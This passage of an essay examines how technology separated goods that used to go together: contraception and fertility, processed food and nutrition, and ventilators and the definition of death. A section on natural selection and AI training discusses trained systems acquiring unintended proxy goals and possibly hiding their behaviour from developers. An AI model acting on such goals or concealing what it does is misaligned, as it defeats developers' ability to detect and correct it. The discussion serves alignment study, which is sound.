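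Myers's account counts against the idea that the pill delayed motherhood, but it is good evidence that the pill separated sex from pregnancy, because more young women were having sex and pregnancies did not increase to match. Myers attributes much of the delay in motherhood to the legalization of abortion. Women had ended pregnancies for centuries before 1970, often at great risk, and the main change in the United States was that doctors could do it openly.

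### Does contraception lower birth rates?

Two recent trials randomly assigned some women to receive cheaper contraception, which avoids the difficulty of separating the effects of laws that change together. In *Does Increasing Financial Access to Contraception in the U.S. Reduce Undesired Pregnancies?*, Bailey, Brito Rebolledo and colleagues (2025) studied 3,172 women at Michigan clinics who said they did not want to become pregnant in the next year. Vouchers for free or discounted contraception reduced pregnancies by 16 per cent and abortions by 12 per cent over 26 months. The estimate for births was also negative, but too uncertain to show an effect.

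*The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility* (Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, with 14,545 households in rural Burkina Faso. Women who got free contraception for three years had just as many births as the others, and the trial was large enough to rule out even a modest reduction. The women were married, according to *The Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility in Burkina Faso*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs such trials. The results most likely differ because the women in Michigan had joined the study wanting to avoid pregnancy, while many of those in Burkina Faso wanted more children.

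The economist Lant Pritchett had already made this argument about whole countries in *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies* (1994). The paper used surveys from dozens of developing countries to compare the average number of births per woman with the number women wanted. Differences in desired fertility accounted for about 90 per cent of the differences in actual fertility, and each extra child wanted was associated with roughly one extra birth. Pritchett estimated that family planning programmes contributed at most 5 per cent. He argued that raising a child costs so much more than contraception that the price of contraception could have little effect on how many children people have.

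Part of that 90 per cent arises because Pritchett's main measure of desired fertility is actual births minus those beyond the number a woman said she wanted, so the two figures share most of their data. When he used women's stated ideal number of children instead, the share fell to 65 per cent, though he attributed the drop to measurement error. A mother may also be reluctant to say that she never wanted one of her children. To avoid this problem, Pritchett used women's answers about whether they wanted more children, and still found a nearly one-to-one relationship.

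Knowles, Akin and Guilkey (1994), in *The Impact of Population Policies*, agreed that social and economic conditions mattered a great deal but denied that the effect of family planning was small. The most telling criticism is that Pritchett drew conclusions about change from a comparison of different countries at about the same time. If contraception prevented one unwanted birth per woman in every country, fertility would fall everywhere, but the differences between countries would stay the same, and desired fertility would explain them just as well as before.

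*The Effects of Family Planning Programs on Wanted and Unwanted Fertility* (Bongaarts, 2021) followed 54 countries over time, which made it possible to separate the two kinds of decline.

| Births per woman | Earliest survey | Latest survey | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 3.80 | 3.29 | 0.51 |
| Unwanted | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| All | 4.80 | 3.96 | 0.84 |

Unwanted births therefore account for 40 per cent of the decline. They accounted for 65 per cent in Asia, Latin America and North Africa, but only 14 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. Bongaarts's explanation is that women who want very large families have few fertile years left in which a birth would be unwanted. As women want fewer children, they spend more years at risk of an unwanted pregnancy, so contraception has to become more common just to keep unwanted births from rising.

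Bongaarts also found that stronger family planning programmes were associated with lower wanted fertility. That complicates Pritchett's distinction between what people want and what contraception lets them do. De Silva and Tenreyro, two economists who studied the international campaign against population growth, describe it as an effort to change ideas about family size as well as to supply contraceptives. If the campaign did change those ideas, some couples wanted only two children partly because of the same programmes that supplied their contraceptives.

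### France before modern contraception

French couples began having fewer children in the eighteenth century, about two hundred years before the pill. In *The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France*, Blanc (2023) dates the start of the decline to before the Revolution, more than a century earlier than in any other country. Blanc attributes it to secularisation, as the Church lost influence over family life.

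Smaller families then spread. Spolaore and Wacziarg (2022), in *Fertility and Modernity*, used the distances between languages to measure how culturally close each region of Europe was to France. Between 1830 and 1970, fertility fell earlier in the culturally closer regions. Europeans had mostly controlled fertility by marrying later, so the new practice was limiting births within marriage. In UCLA Anderson Review, Wacziarg speculates that eighteenth-century libertine novels helped it spread by popularising the idea that sex could be for pleasure.

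The fertility decline began without any new invention. Withdrawal was an ancient method, and French peasants in 1780 had few means of contraception that their grandparents lacked. But more of them wanted to limit births and thought it acceptable. The decline is therefore a poor example of technology separating two goods, at least in its early stages.

This doesn't support the threshold claim either. If couples could already have sex with fewer children in 1780, the two goods had partly separated at a very low capability level. The pill made the separation easier and more reliable, and IVF added new options. The process looks gradual, and its latest step came well before advanced AI.

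### How many children people have, and how many they want

The average woman worldwide now has about 2.2 children, compared with about five in the 1960s, according to the United Nations. More than half of countries are below 2.1, the level at which a population replaces itself. South Korea's figure was 0.75 in 2024.

Low fertility need not mean that people have lost something they value, since many wanted smaller families. But it is still common for people to have children they did not plan, or fewer children than they hoped for. In 2025 the United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA) published a survey of about 14,000 adults in 14 countries. Among those of reproductive age, 11 per cent expected to have fewer children than they wanted and 7 per cent expected to have more. Of those over 50, 31 per cent said they had fewer than they considered ideal. About a third of all adults had experienced an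 unintended pregnancy.

It's hard to say how much contraception contributes to the shortfall. Respondents most often blamed money (39 per cent), while only 12 per cent cited infertility. But before reliable contraception, a couple who kept waiting for a better job or a bigger flat might well have had a baby anyway. Now they have to decide to have one, and some will decide too late.

IVF restores part of the link by helping people who postponed children to have them. It accounted for 3.1 per cent of births in the United Kingdom and 2.6 per cent in the United States in 2023, and for more than a tenth in Japan. Worldwide, it has produced over 10 million babies. But it can do little about the age of a woman's eggs, and its success rate falls steeply in her forties unless she uses donor eggs or eggs she froze when she was younger.

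Some researchers hope to remove that limit by making eggs from other cells. Japanese scientists have bred healthy mice this way. In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported making 82 human eggs with genetic material from skin cells. About 9 per cent of them developed for six days after fertilisation, and all of those embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The team expected at least another decade of research before any clinical trial. If the method ever works, two men could have a child genetically related to both.

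Parents can already buy embryo selection. Several American companies score IVF embryos for the risk of common diseases, and some also score them for height or intelligence. In 2019, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would produce an expected gain of about 2.5 IQ points. One company has since advertised a gain of more than six. Cheap laboratory-made eggs would give parents many more embryos to choose from, but the gain would grow slowly. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of a hundred embryos is on average only about 1.6 times as far above the mean as the best of ten.

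### Natural selection and AI training

Writers on AI usually bring up contraception to make a different point, that natural selection favours passing on genes but hardly anyone values this in itself. If people did, men would be eager to donate sperm, and a woman would regard two nieces as a full substitute for a daughter, because together they carry as many of her genes.

Many people deeply value having children. Contraception let people have sex without having children, which bears on the threshold claim because both are human goods. It also let people satisfy their desires while leaving fewer copies of their genes. This second effect, like the sugar example, is a divergence between human desires and what natural selection favours, so it doesn't count against the threshold claim.

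The analogy with AI training is about this divergence. Natural selection kept the genes that led to the most descendants, which gave people a desire for sex because sex reliably led to descendants under the conditions of the time. When people found ways to have sex without having children, they used them, and they continued to do so after learning about evolution. Similarly, AI developers adjust a system until its behaviour scores well in training, but the system might end up with goals that only happened to go with high scores. Once it has more options, it might pursue those goals in ways its developers never intended. Evan Hubinger and colleagues made this comparison in an influential 2019 paper on systems that learn goals of their own, and Soares relies on it too.

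Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, objects that evolution is the wrong comparison. Natural selection can change people's desires only indirectly, through the genes of later generations, which build brains that then learn for decades from their own experience. Training changes the AI system itself, at every step, in response to what it has just done. Pope thinks this is more like how a person learns from rewards within a single lifetime, and people do tend to become attached to the things that rewarded them. His objection weakens the analogy considerably but doesn't remove the worry, because two siblings brought up with the same rewards can still want very different things.

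Developers also have foresight, so they can test a system, notice that it has found the equivalent of contraception, and retrain it before it is widely used. Natural selection could not correct human desires in this way before contraception spread. How much this helps depends on whether developers can recognise the new options in advance, and whether a more capable system would hide what it was doing.

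Another objection, from the AI writer Jacob Cannell, is that humans have been a spectacular success by the standard of natural selection. There are over eight billion of us, far more than of any other ape. Defenders of the analogy can point to South Korea, where each generation is now well under half the size of the last. But selection has not stopped. People who want children for their own sake leave more descendants than people who only want sex, so the desire for children should become more common to the extent that it is heritable.

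French couples had smaller families without any new technology, and women in Burkina Faso were given a very effective one and had as many children as before. In both cases, what people wanted and what their neighbours approved of mattered more than what they were able to do. This also challenges the usual account, in which people's behaviour stays close to what natural selection favours until a powerful new technology arrives. If AI systems are similar, a gain in capability might not change a system's behaviour, while a shift in its goals or circumstances might change it a great deal even without such a gain.

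## Taste and nutrition: processed food and appetite drugs

People want food that tastes good and food that keeps them healthy. Before anyone could refine sugar or press oil cheaply, the same foods mostly supplied both. The sweetest were honey and ripe fruit, which provided energy, and fruit also provided vitamin C. Fatty meat and nuts were even richer in energy, since a gram of fat contains more than twice as many calories as a gram of sugar. Most plants contain little sodium, which nerves and muscles need, so people who ate little meat and lived far from the sea could run short of salt. Anyone who enjoyed sweet, fatty and salty food would have eaten more of what was hard to get.

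Other animals' tastes fit their diets too. Cats, which eat almost nothing but meat, can't taste sugar because one of the genes for their sweet receptor no longer works.

Taste was therefore a proxy for nutrition. It worked because people could seldom change how a food tasted without changing how well it nourished them. Early exceptions included a sweet syrup that Roman cooks made by boiling grape juice in lead pots, which left enough lead in the syrup to make it poisonous.

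### Refining and fortification

Refining let people keep the sweetness of a plant and throw away the rest. The average person in Britain ate about 4 pounds of sugar a year in 1700 and about 90 pounds by 1900, and tooth decay became much more common.

Rice is a clearer case. White rice cooks faster and keeps longer than brown rice, and many people prefer its taste, but milling removes the layer that contains most of the vitamin B1. In the nineteenth century, steam-powered mills made white rice cheap in much of Asia. Beriberi, a disease of the nerves and heart caused by a lack of this vitamin, spread among people who ate little else. On one Japanese naval voyage in 1882–83, 169 of 376 men fell ill and 25 died. The naval doctor Takaki Kanehiro then persuaded the navy to send a second ship along the same route with more meat, milk and bread. Hardly anyone on it fell ill, and nobody died of the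 disease.

Later technology put many of the nutrients back. American manufacturers began adding iodine to salt in 1924, and goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland, became rare where it had been common. In the 1940s millers added B vitamins and iron to white flour, which helped to end pellagra, a deficiency disease that had killed thousands a year in the American South. Since 1998 they have also had to add folic acid, which reduced spina bifida and similar birth defects by roughly a quarter to a third. Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*, point out that fortified foods still provide iron, folate, calcium and vitamin E, which many diets lack. Preservatives also prevent food poisoning and waste.

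For several decades, food became tastier, more plentiful and better for people, and even weight gain was healthy at first. Doctors measure weight for height with the body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. They consider 20 to 25 about right and call people above 30 obese. Between 1894 and 1961, the average BMI of American men in their forties rose from 23.6 to 26.0, a gain of about 16 pounds for a typical man. Cutler, Glaeser and Shapiro (2003) note in *Why Have Americans Become More Obese?* that for most of the twentieth century Americans weighed less than was best for a long life, so heavier people were generally healthier.

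### Cheap preparation and American weight

After 1960 the extra weight did more harm. Over the next four decades, the share of American adults who were obese rose from 13 to 27 per cent.

Cutler and colleagues argue that the main cause was a fall in the time it takes to prepare food. People could always make chips or cream-filled cakes at home if they were willing to peel, fry and bake, but few did so often. Better packaging, preservatives and freezing then let factories cook food centrally and ship it anywhere, and flavour chemists worked out what made certain foods appealing and synthesised it. The share of American households with a microwave oven rose from 8 per cent in 1978 to 83 per cent in 1999. Married women without jobs spent 138 minutes a day cooking and washing up in 1965, but only 69 minutes in 1995. The price of food rose only 3 per cent more slowly than other prices between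 1970 and 1999.

If cooking time had limited how much people ate, they should now eat more often, not just more at each meal. Surveys suggest that they do. Between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, American men reported eating 268 more calories a day, and 241 of these came from snacks. Calories at dinner fell, which counts against the popular view that large restaurant portions caused the increase. Consumption also grew most for foods that need the most commercial preparation. Obesity was more common in countries with less regulation of prices and food, and in Italy, where people were slim, few households had a microwave.

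These comparisons cover only 13 types of food and at most 22 countries, so other differences could explain some of the results. But the theory only has to explain an extra 100 to 150 calories a day, about as much as a can of Pepsi, which is enough to account for the typical weight gain.

The weight gain was very uneven. Between the early 1970s and the early 1990s, the median BMI rose by 0.9, but the 95th percentile rose by 2.7. Cutler and colleagues think self-control explains the difference. Many people plan to start a diet tomorrow because they value an immediate pleasure much more than one even half an hour away. Someone who would never bake biscuits mid-afternoon may still buy them from a vending machine ten feet away. Mass preparation removed the cooking time that used to protect such people from their own impatience.

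### Supernormal stimuli

A common explanation of overeating comes from the study of animals. In the 1940s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen studied how newly hatched herring gulls beg for food by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. The chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. Similarly, oystercatchers tried to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of their own. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus because it triggers a response more strongly than the natural object for which the response evolved. A chick that pecks at anything long, thin and red normally gets fed, but not when the object is a painted rod.

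On this view, a doughnut exaggerates the taste of fruit as the rod exaggerates the gull's bill. The comparison is partly apt, since manufacturers can make food sweeter, fattier and saltier than almost anything in nature and adjust it to suit people's tastes. But gull chicks peck by instinct soon after hatching, whereas people learn to like foods, tire of them and know what they are eating. A doughnut also differs from an apple in price, texture and calories per mouthful, so its popularity doesn't show that people eat too many because of the exaggerated taste.

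If processed food is a supernormal stimulus, people should eat more of it than of ordinary food, and probably enjoy it more too. Feeding trials can test both predictions.

### Two feeding trials

Ultra-processed foods, such as soft drinks, packaged snacks and most mass-produced bread, are industrial products that combine cheap food extracts with additives. In *Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019), 20 adults lived in a ward of the US National Institutes of Health. They spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers offered everyone about twice as many calories as they needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. The food offered on the two diets contained similar amounts of sugar, fat and fibre.

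People ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one, and all the extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat. They gained weight on the ultra-processed diet and lost weight on the unprocessed one, yet they rated the two about equally pleasant. They also ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and the solid food in those meals had about 85 per cent more calories per gram.

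*Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial in which participants lived at home. They worked at a London hospital, were overweight or obese, and already got at least half their calories from ultra-processed food. They ate an ultra-processed diet and a minimally processed diet for eight weeks each, with a four-week break in between. Both diets followed the British government's advice on healthy eating. The researchers delivered all the food for free, and participants could again eat as much as they liked.

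| | NIH trial, 2019 | London trial, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20, half of them women | 55, of whom 50 were women |
| Time on each diet | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Weight change, ultra-processed diet | +0.9 kg | −0.9 kg (−1.05%) |
| Weight change, unprocessed or minimally processed diet | −0.9 kg | −1.8 kg (−2.06%) |
| Extra calories a day on the ultra-processed diet | 508, weighed by staff | 327, reported by participants |
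| How people rated the food | Similar | Similar overall, but ultra-processed food scored higher for flavour |

In London, people lost weight even on the ultra-processed diet, probably because it was much healthier than what they usually ate. They lost about twice as much on the minimally processed diet and found their cravings easier to control, but LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, fell more on the ultra-processed diet. Ten people dropped out while on the minimally processed diet and none while on the other. Even with free food delivered to their homes, participants rated the healthier, minimally processed diet lower for flavour and found it more trouble to prepare.

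Both trials have limits. The NIH study was small and short, and the gap in calories eaten between the diets narrowed as it went on. The gap was still 459 calories a day in the second week, but at the same rate of decline it would have closed within about another month. Rutigliani and colleagues think the effect was probably temporary. In the London trial, many participants didn't return their food diaries, and people lost less weight on whichever diet came second, partly because they followed it less closely.

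Louie (2026), in *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence*, raises the more basic problem that the diets in these trials differed in taste, texture and nutrients as well as processing, so the results can't show that processing itself was responsible. The ultra-processed category also includes both sugary drinks and wholegrain bread. Rutigliani and colleagues add that American obesity rose from about 12 per cent in 1980 to almost 35 per cent in 2016, while the share of food that was highly processed hardly changed. Processing alone doesn't easily explain this. Cutler's theory fits better, since people could eat more in total while the processed share stayed the same. Food also became more calorie-dense. *Ultra-Processed Foods and Metabolic Dysfunction*, a review, reports that foods with more than two calories per gram rose from about 37 per cent in the late 1980s to about 47 per cent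 in 2018.

More recent experiments have tried to match the diets more closely. *Even when calories and nutrients match* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a trial of two meals with nearly identical nutrients. The ultra-processed meal caused a substantially larger surge of insulin and a slower shift towards burning carbohydrate. This suggests that processing itself matters, but a larger insulin surge after a meal does not show that processing causes obesity. *One Diet Change May Ease Depression Symptoms in Just 4 Weeks* (Öz, 2026) describes a trial that recruited only 20 people with depression. Their symptoms were milder during four weeks with little ultra-processed food.

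### Was it the taste?

The equal pleasantness ratings are evidence against the simplest version of the supernormal account. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* argues that the NIH trial failed to confirm that people overeat processed food because its appeal is unnaturally strong, and points to eating speed and calories per gram instead. A Dutch trial, reported in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, supports the role of eating speed. Participants spent two weeks on each of two diets, both about 95 per cent ultra-processed but different in texture, and consumed more calories on the one they could eat faster.

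Appetite still responds to what food contains. *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, a reanalysis of the NIH trial, finds that people on the unprocessed diet chose larger meals with fewer calories, and attributes this to "nutritional intelligence". Another reanalysis, *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, finds that people are sensitive to the calories in energy-rich meals, so they do not eat the same weight of food whatever it contains.

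Taste may still matter. Fortune (2025) reported interim results from a follow-up trial at the NIH. Its first 18 participants ate about 1,000 more calories a day on an ultra-processed diet than on a minimally processed one when the ultra-processed food was energy-dense and "hyperpalatable" (high in combinations such as fat with salt). They ate less when the researchers changed those two qualities, though the food was still ultra-processed.

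Processed food can make people eat more without giving them more pleasure at each meal, so the comparison with Tinbergen's gulls fits how much people eat better than how much they enjoy it. People also value convenience, which may have diverged from health as much as taste has.

### Reformulation and sugar taxes

Reformulation is meant to make convenient, tasty food healthy again. The London trial suggests that this partly works. People lost weight on its ultra-processed diet, which relied on nutritionally improved cereals, ready meals and plant-based products, but they lost less than on the other diet.

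Taxes can push manufacturers to change their recipes. In 2018 Britain introduced a levy of 18p a litre on soft drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, and 24p on those with at least 8 grams. The government had announced the levy two years earlier, which gave companies time to cut sugar before it took effect. By early 2019 the share of drinks above the lower threshold had fallen from about half to about 15 per cent. The average household was buying roughly 10 per cent less sugar in soft drinks, but the same volume of drinks. Among girls aged 10 and 11, obesity was about 8 per cent lower than expected from earlier trends, although researchers found no such difference among boys or younger children. From 2028 the levy will start at 4.5 grams and also cover sweetened milk drinks.

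Mexico's tax, which began in 2014, works mainly through price. It added one peso to each litre of sugary drink, and over the first two years people bought about 8 per cent less than researchers would have expected without the tax. Mexicans who cut back gave up some pleasure for the sake of health, whereas British drinkers could often keep buying the same brand.

Many British manufacturers replaced sugar with artificial sweeteners, which separate sweetness from calories. People used this further separation to bring taste and health back together, though it may not have worked completely. In 2023 the World Health Organization advised against using sweeteners to control weight because it found no long-term benefit and some signs of harm. Those signs may appear because people who are already gaining weight are more likely to choose sweeteners.

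### GLP-1 drugs

Semaglutide, which Novo Nordisk sells as Ozempic and Wegovy, changes the eater's appetite, whereas reformulation changes the food. Like other GLP-1 drugs, it imitates a hormone that the gut releases after meals, and it makes people feel full sooner and think about food less. In a trial of 1,961 adults who were overweight or obese, those who injected it weekly lost 14.9 per cent of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2.4 per cent on a placebo. In a larger trial of 17,604 people who had heart disease but not diabetes, it reduced heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease by 20 per cent.

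The drugs also affect which foods people want. Economists at Cornell University found that households cut their grocery spending by about 5 per cent within six months of a member starting a GLP-1 drug, with some of the largest cuts in crisps and similar snacks. People on the drugs can eat roughly what is good for them even though the shops and vending machines around them haven't changed.

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 12.4 per cent of American adults said they were taking injections of this kind to lose weight, up from 5.8 per cent in early 2024. The share of adults who were obese, based on self-reported height and weight, fell from 39.9 per cent in 2022 to 37.0 per cent in 2025. It fell most among people aged 40 to 64, who were also the most likely to take the drugs. The drugs would explain the whole decline if slightly under a quarter of these users had dropped below a BMI of 30, which is plausible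 for drugs this effective. But people tend to understate their weight, and the decline could have other causes. In government surveys that weigh people, 40.3 per cent of adults were obese in 2021–2023, before most of the growth in use.

The drugs bring appetite back in line with nutritional needs only while people take them. Researchers at Oxford who combined 37 studies in 2026 estimated that people who stop taking weight-loss drugs regain about 0.4 kilograms a month and return to their original weight in less than two years. Many people stop because of cost, nausea or other side effects. In American records up to 2023, about two-thirds of patients without diabetes who started a GLP-1 drug stopped within a year.

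Some users also say they enjoy food less. For them, the drug improves health partly by reducing the pleasure that had competed with health. This is nearly the opposite of how a drug that produces pleasure directly works. Others are glad to lose their constant cravings and still enjoy their meals.

### Did eaters lose anything they valued?

Economists have an objection to calling any of this a loss. An article in Choices, an agricultural economics magazine, summarises Lakdawalla and Philipson's argument that technology made calories cheaper and exercise more expensive, and that people responded sensibly by eating more and moving less. If people preferred pleasure and spare time to a lower weight, they got what they wanted.

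Someone who knowingly gives up health for pleasure and convenience may be choosing wisely, but is still choosing between values that already diverge. The claim that values diverge only at capability levels we have not yet reached would therefore still be false. People could always overeat at a feast, but for most of history few could afford to do it every day.

It is harder to say whether eaters are better off. Cutler and colleagues estimate that mass preparation of food saved the average American 20 minutes a day, while working off the 10 pounds they gained would take about 15 minutes of walking or jogging a day. They conclude that most people gained from the change, but that those with severe self-control problems may have lost.

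The rise in BMI was larger at the 95th percentile than on average. For a man of 5 feet 9 inches, it amounts to about 18 pounds, which by the same arithmetic would take 27 minutes a day to work off. Women also got most of the time savings. Married men spent slightly more time on cooking and washing up in 1995 than in 1965, yet obesity among them roughly doubled between the early 1970s and the early 1990s. They may have benefited in other ways, such as from more varied food or their wives' extra free time.

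People's behaviour suggests that many were not content with the exchange. When Cutler and colleagues wrote, Americans spent between $40 billion and $100 billion a year on dieting, and heavy people typically wanted to weigh much less than they did. People's choices can differ from what benefits them in many parts of life, but here people often said so themselves and paid to change it. The demand for GLP-1 drugs is stronger evidence, since someone who had weighed the pleasure of eating against its drawbacks and was happy with the result would have little reason to buy a drug that reduces their appetite.

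## Breath, heartbeat and consciousness: the ventilator and the definition of death

The mechanical ventilator led people who had always agreed about who was dead to disagree about what death was. This was a conceptual separation, unlike the case of someone who eats too many doughnuts but can still tell pleasure from health.

Before the 1950s, when breathing, heartbeat or brain function failed, the other two failed within minutes. A severe brain injury stopped a person's breathing, and without oxygen the heart soon stopped too. If the heart stopped first, the brain lost its blood supply and died. Nobody had to decide which of the three losses counted as death. According to *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (Beecher et al., 1968), the lack of a heartbeat had been a "sufficiently accurate" sign of death since ancient times.

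### Patients who were partly alive

During a polio epidemic in 1952, doctors in Copenhagen pumped air into the lungs of patients who could not breathe for themselves. This halved deaths from the disease, according to *The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain*, and led to what is usually considered the first intensive care unit. Many of these patients were awake, so nobody doubted that they were alive.

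Heart surgery provided the opposite case. By the 1960s surgeons could stop a patient's heart while a bypass machine circulated the blood. *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination* explains that this kept cardiac arrest from leading to brain death. These patients woke up afterwards, so a person could evidently survive for a while without a heartbeat.

Patients with destroyed brains were harder to classify. In 1954 Robert Schwab, a neurologist in Boston, examined a patient on a ventilator after a massive brain haemorrhage. The heart was beating, but the patient had no reflexes, made no effort to breathe and showed no electrical activity in the brain. Schwab and his colleagues decided that the patient was dead and turned off the ventilator. *History of brain death as death* (De Georgia, 2014) contrasts this decision with the reluctance of the French neurologists Mollaret and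 Goulon to call similar patients dead before their hearts stopped. In 1959 they described these patients' state as *coma dépassé*, or "beyond coma". All of their patients died of cardiac arrest within days. Both sides knew that such patients would not recover, and disagreed only about whether they had already died.

The question also reached the courts. Hugh and Lucy Smith crashed their car in Arkansas in April 1957. He died at the scene, and she died in hospital after 17 days in a coma. A petitioner argued that they had died together, because both lost their "power to will" at the same instant. In 1958 the state's Supreme Court dismissed the argument, holding that someone who is breathing is not dead, even if unconscious.

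### The Harvard committee

In 1968 a Harvard Medical School committee chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher proposed irreversible coma as a new criterion for death. Patients had to be unresponsive even to intense pain, make no movement or attempt to breathe, and have no reflexes. A flat electroencephalogram, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, confirmed the diagnosis. Doctors had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out hypothermia and drugs such as barbiturates, which can produce the same signs. The committee also advised doctors to declare death before turning off the ventilator, because under the law then in force they would otherwise be turning it off on someone still legally alive.

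Beecher and colleagues gave two reasons for a new definition. Comatose patients were a burden on their families and took up hospital beds, and the old criteria caused controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplants. These are reasons to want such patients to count as dead, but they don't show that the patients are dead. In *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (Harvard Gazette, 2018), Truog says that the committee could identify patients who would never wake up, but that it isn't obvious such patients are dead.

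The committee's members were unsure. Schwab, who had been confident in 1954, now urged Beecher not to redefine death. Joseph Murray, a transplant surgeon, crossed out "irreversible coma" in a draft and wrote "death". As a compromise, the published version described a brain that can never work again as dead "for all practical purposes".

Critics have accused the committee of redefining death to obtain organs. De Georgia rejects this because Schwab was already working on the idea in the early 1950s, when transplantation had barely begun. But Murray asked Beecher in a letter whether society could justify burying usable organs, so the motive was also present.

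### Four views of death

American states began to recognise brain death during the 1970s, with varying criteria. In 1980 lawyers drafted a model law, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, which a presidential commission recommended in 1981. Under the Act, a person is dead if he or she has irreversibly lost either circulation and breathing, or all functions of the entire brain, including the brainstem, which controls breathing and wakefulness. Every state now has some version of this rule. Because the Act accepts either criterion, people with different ideas of death could support it.

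The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* sets out four main views, which classify patients differently.

| View | Death is the irreversible loss of | Brain-dead patient on a ventilator | Permanently unconscious patient who breathes unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-brain | All functions of the brain | Dead | Alive |
| Brainstem | Consciousness and the ability to breathe | Dead | Alive |
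| Higher-brain | The capacity for consciousness | Dead | Dead |
| Circulatory | Circulation and breathing | Alive | Alive |

The presidential commission defended the whole-brain view by arguing that the brain makes the body a single organism, and that without it only a collection of organs remains. The neurologist Alan Shewmon challenged this in 1998 by pointing to brain-dead patients whose bodies, on a ventilator, still absorbed food, healed wounds and fought infections. A few carried pregnancies. Defenders reply that a body so dependent on technology no longer coordinates its own functions. They add that few people would think a decapitated person had survived because a machine kept the body going. But many patients diagnosed as brain-dead still release a hormone that regulates the body's water, so they may not have lost "all functions" of the brain.

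The **brainstem view**, adopted in Britain by doctors in 1976, avoids this difficulty because what it requires can be tested directly. Its critics worry that an injury confined to the brainstem might leave some awareness that no bedside test could detect. Defenders answer that doctors must first identify an injury that explains the loss of consciousness. A patient with a dead brainstem but some electrical activity elsewhere in the brain could count as dead in Britain but not in the United States.

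Many philosophers prefer the **higher-brain view**, according to which people are essentially conscious beings and cease to exist once they can never be conscious again. No country has adopted it. Doctors can't reliably tell who is permanently unconscious, and in 2006 researchers found signs of awareness in a woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state. The view also implies that someone can be dead while still breathing.

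The **circulatory view** applies to other animals as well as people, and makes it very unlikely that anyone will be declared dead too soon. But it does not easily account for an imagined case in which a machine keeps a severed head conscious, since most people would surely call the head alive. If lawmakers adopted a strict version, they would have to stop most transplants of vital organs or abandon the "dead donor rule", under which surgeons may take such organs only from the dead.

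The philosopher Winston Chiong suggests that none of these definitions is uniquely correct. An ordinary corpse is unconscious, does not breathe, has no pulse, cannot grow and has begun to decay. Someone who learned the word "dead" from such corpses could not tell which of these features were essential, just as the child in Alexander's essay could not tell which part of a happy life the word "happy" meant.

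### Jahi McMath

In December 2013 Jahi McMath, aged 13, bled heavily after throat surgery in Oakland, California, and her heart stopped. Doctors restarted it but found that she was brain-dead, and a court-appointed neurologist agreed. *Re A (A Child) and the United Kingdom Code of Practice* recounts that her parents believed, as Christians, that death comes when the heart stops, and her heart was still beating. The judge ruled that she was dead under California law.

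Her mother then took her to New Jersey, where the law lets people reject brain death on religious grounds. Doctors there treated her as a living patient for four and a half years, during which she went through puberty, according to *The Extraordinary Case of Jahi McMath* (2021). In June 2018, after liver failure, she died by New Jersey's standard too, and she has two death certificates dated more than four years apart.

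Part of the disagreement was about the facts. Shewmon concluded that she had regained minimal consciousness and had never been brain-dead. *When does life end?* explains his theory that a little blood still reached her brain, too little for the tests to detect but enough to allow some recovery. If he is right, she was alive on all four views, and the hospital had misdiagnosed her.

But her parents' belief did not depend on her recovering consciousness. Better brain scans could have shown whether the diagnosis was right, yet the family might still have disagreed with the hospital about whether a girl with a beating heart could be dead.

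### Restarting the circulation of the dead

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states, began trying to revise the Act in 2021 but gave up in September 2023 because the parties could not agree. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on the Act's history, argues that the discussions exposed an error in the Act's scientific basis. The Act's drafters had believed that the body soon dies without the brain, but biological life can continue for years. The old wording remains in force in 2026. Britain has moved further towards a single standard. Under a code of practice that took effect in January 2025, loss of circulation shows that someone is dead because it permanently stops the brain.

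Among other changes, the American commission considered replacing "irreversible" with "permanent", an option in the Uniform Law Commission's *Determination of Death Act* (2023). The difference matters for organ donation. When a family withdraws life support, doctors wait until the patient's heart stops, usually allow another five minutes, and then declare death. They could often restart the heart, so the loss of circulation may not be irreversible. But it is permanent if the heart won't restart by itself and nobody intends to restart it.

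In normothermic regional perfusion (NRP), surgeons restart the donor's circulation a few minutes after death is declared. They first block the arteries to the head to keep blood from reaching the brain, then connect the body to a pump that sends warm blood to the organs. This keeps the organs healthier for transplant, and more than 109,000 Americans are waiting for one. Lainie Friedman Ross, a bioethicist, objects in NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) that NRP reverses the condition that made the donor dead. Raymond Lynch, the federal official in charge of transplantation, replies that the procedure is safe and ethical when surgeons do it properly.

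The dispute became more urgent after some donors showed signs of life when blood reached their brains. On 6 November 2026 the board of the national transplant network approved the first uniform policy on NRP, to take effect on 6 December. Surgeons will have to cut the arteries to the head as well as clamp them, so that any blood that gets past the clamp drains away. Critics say most surgeons already do both, and the policy doesn't address whether the donors are dead.

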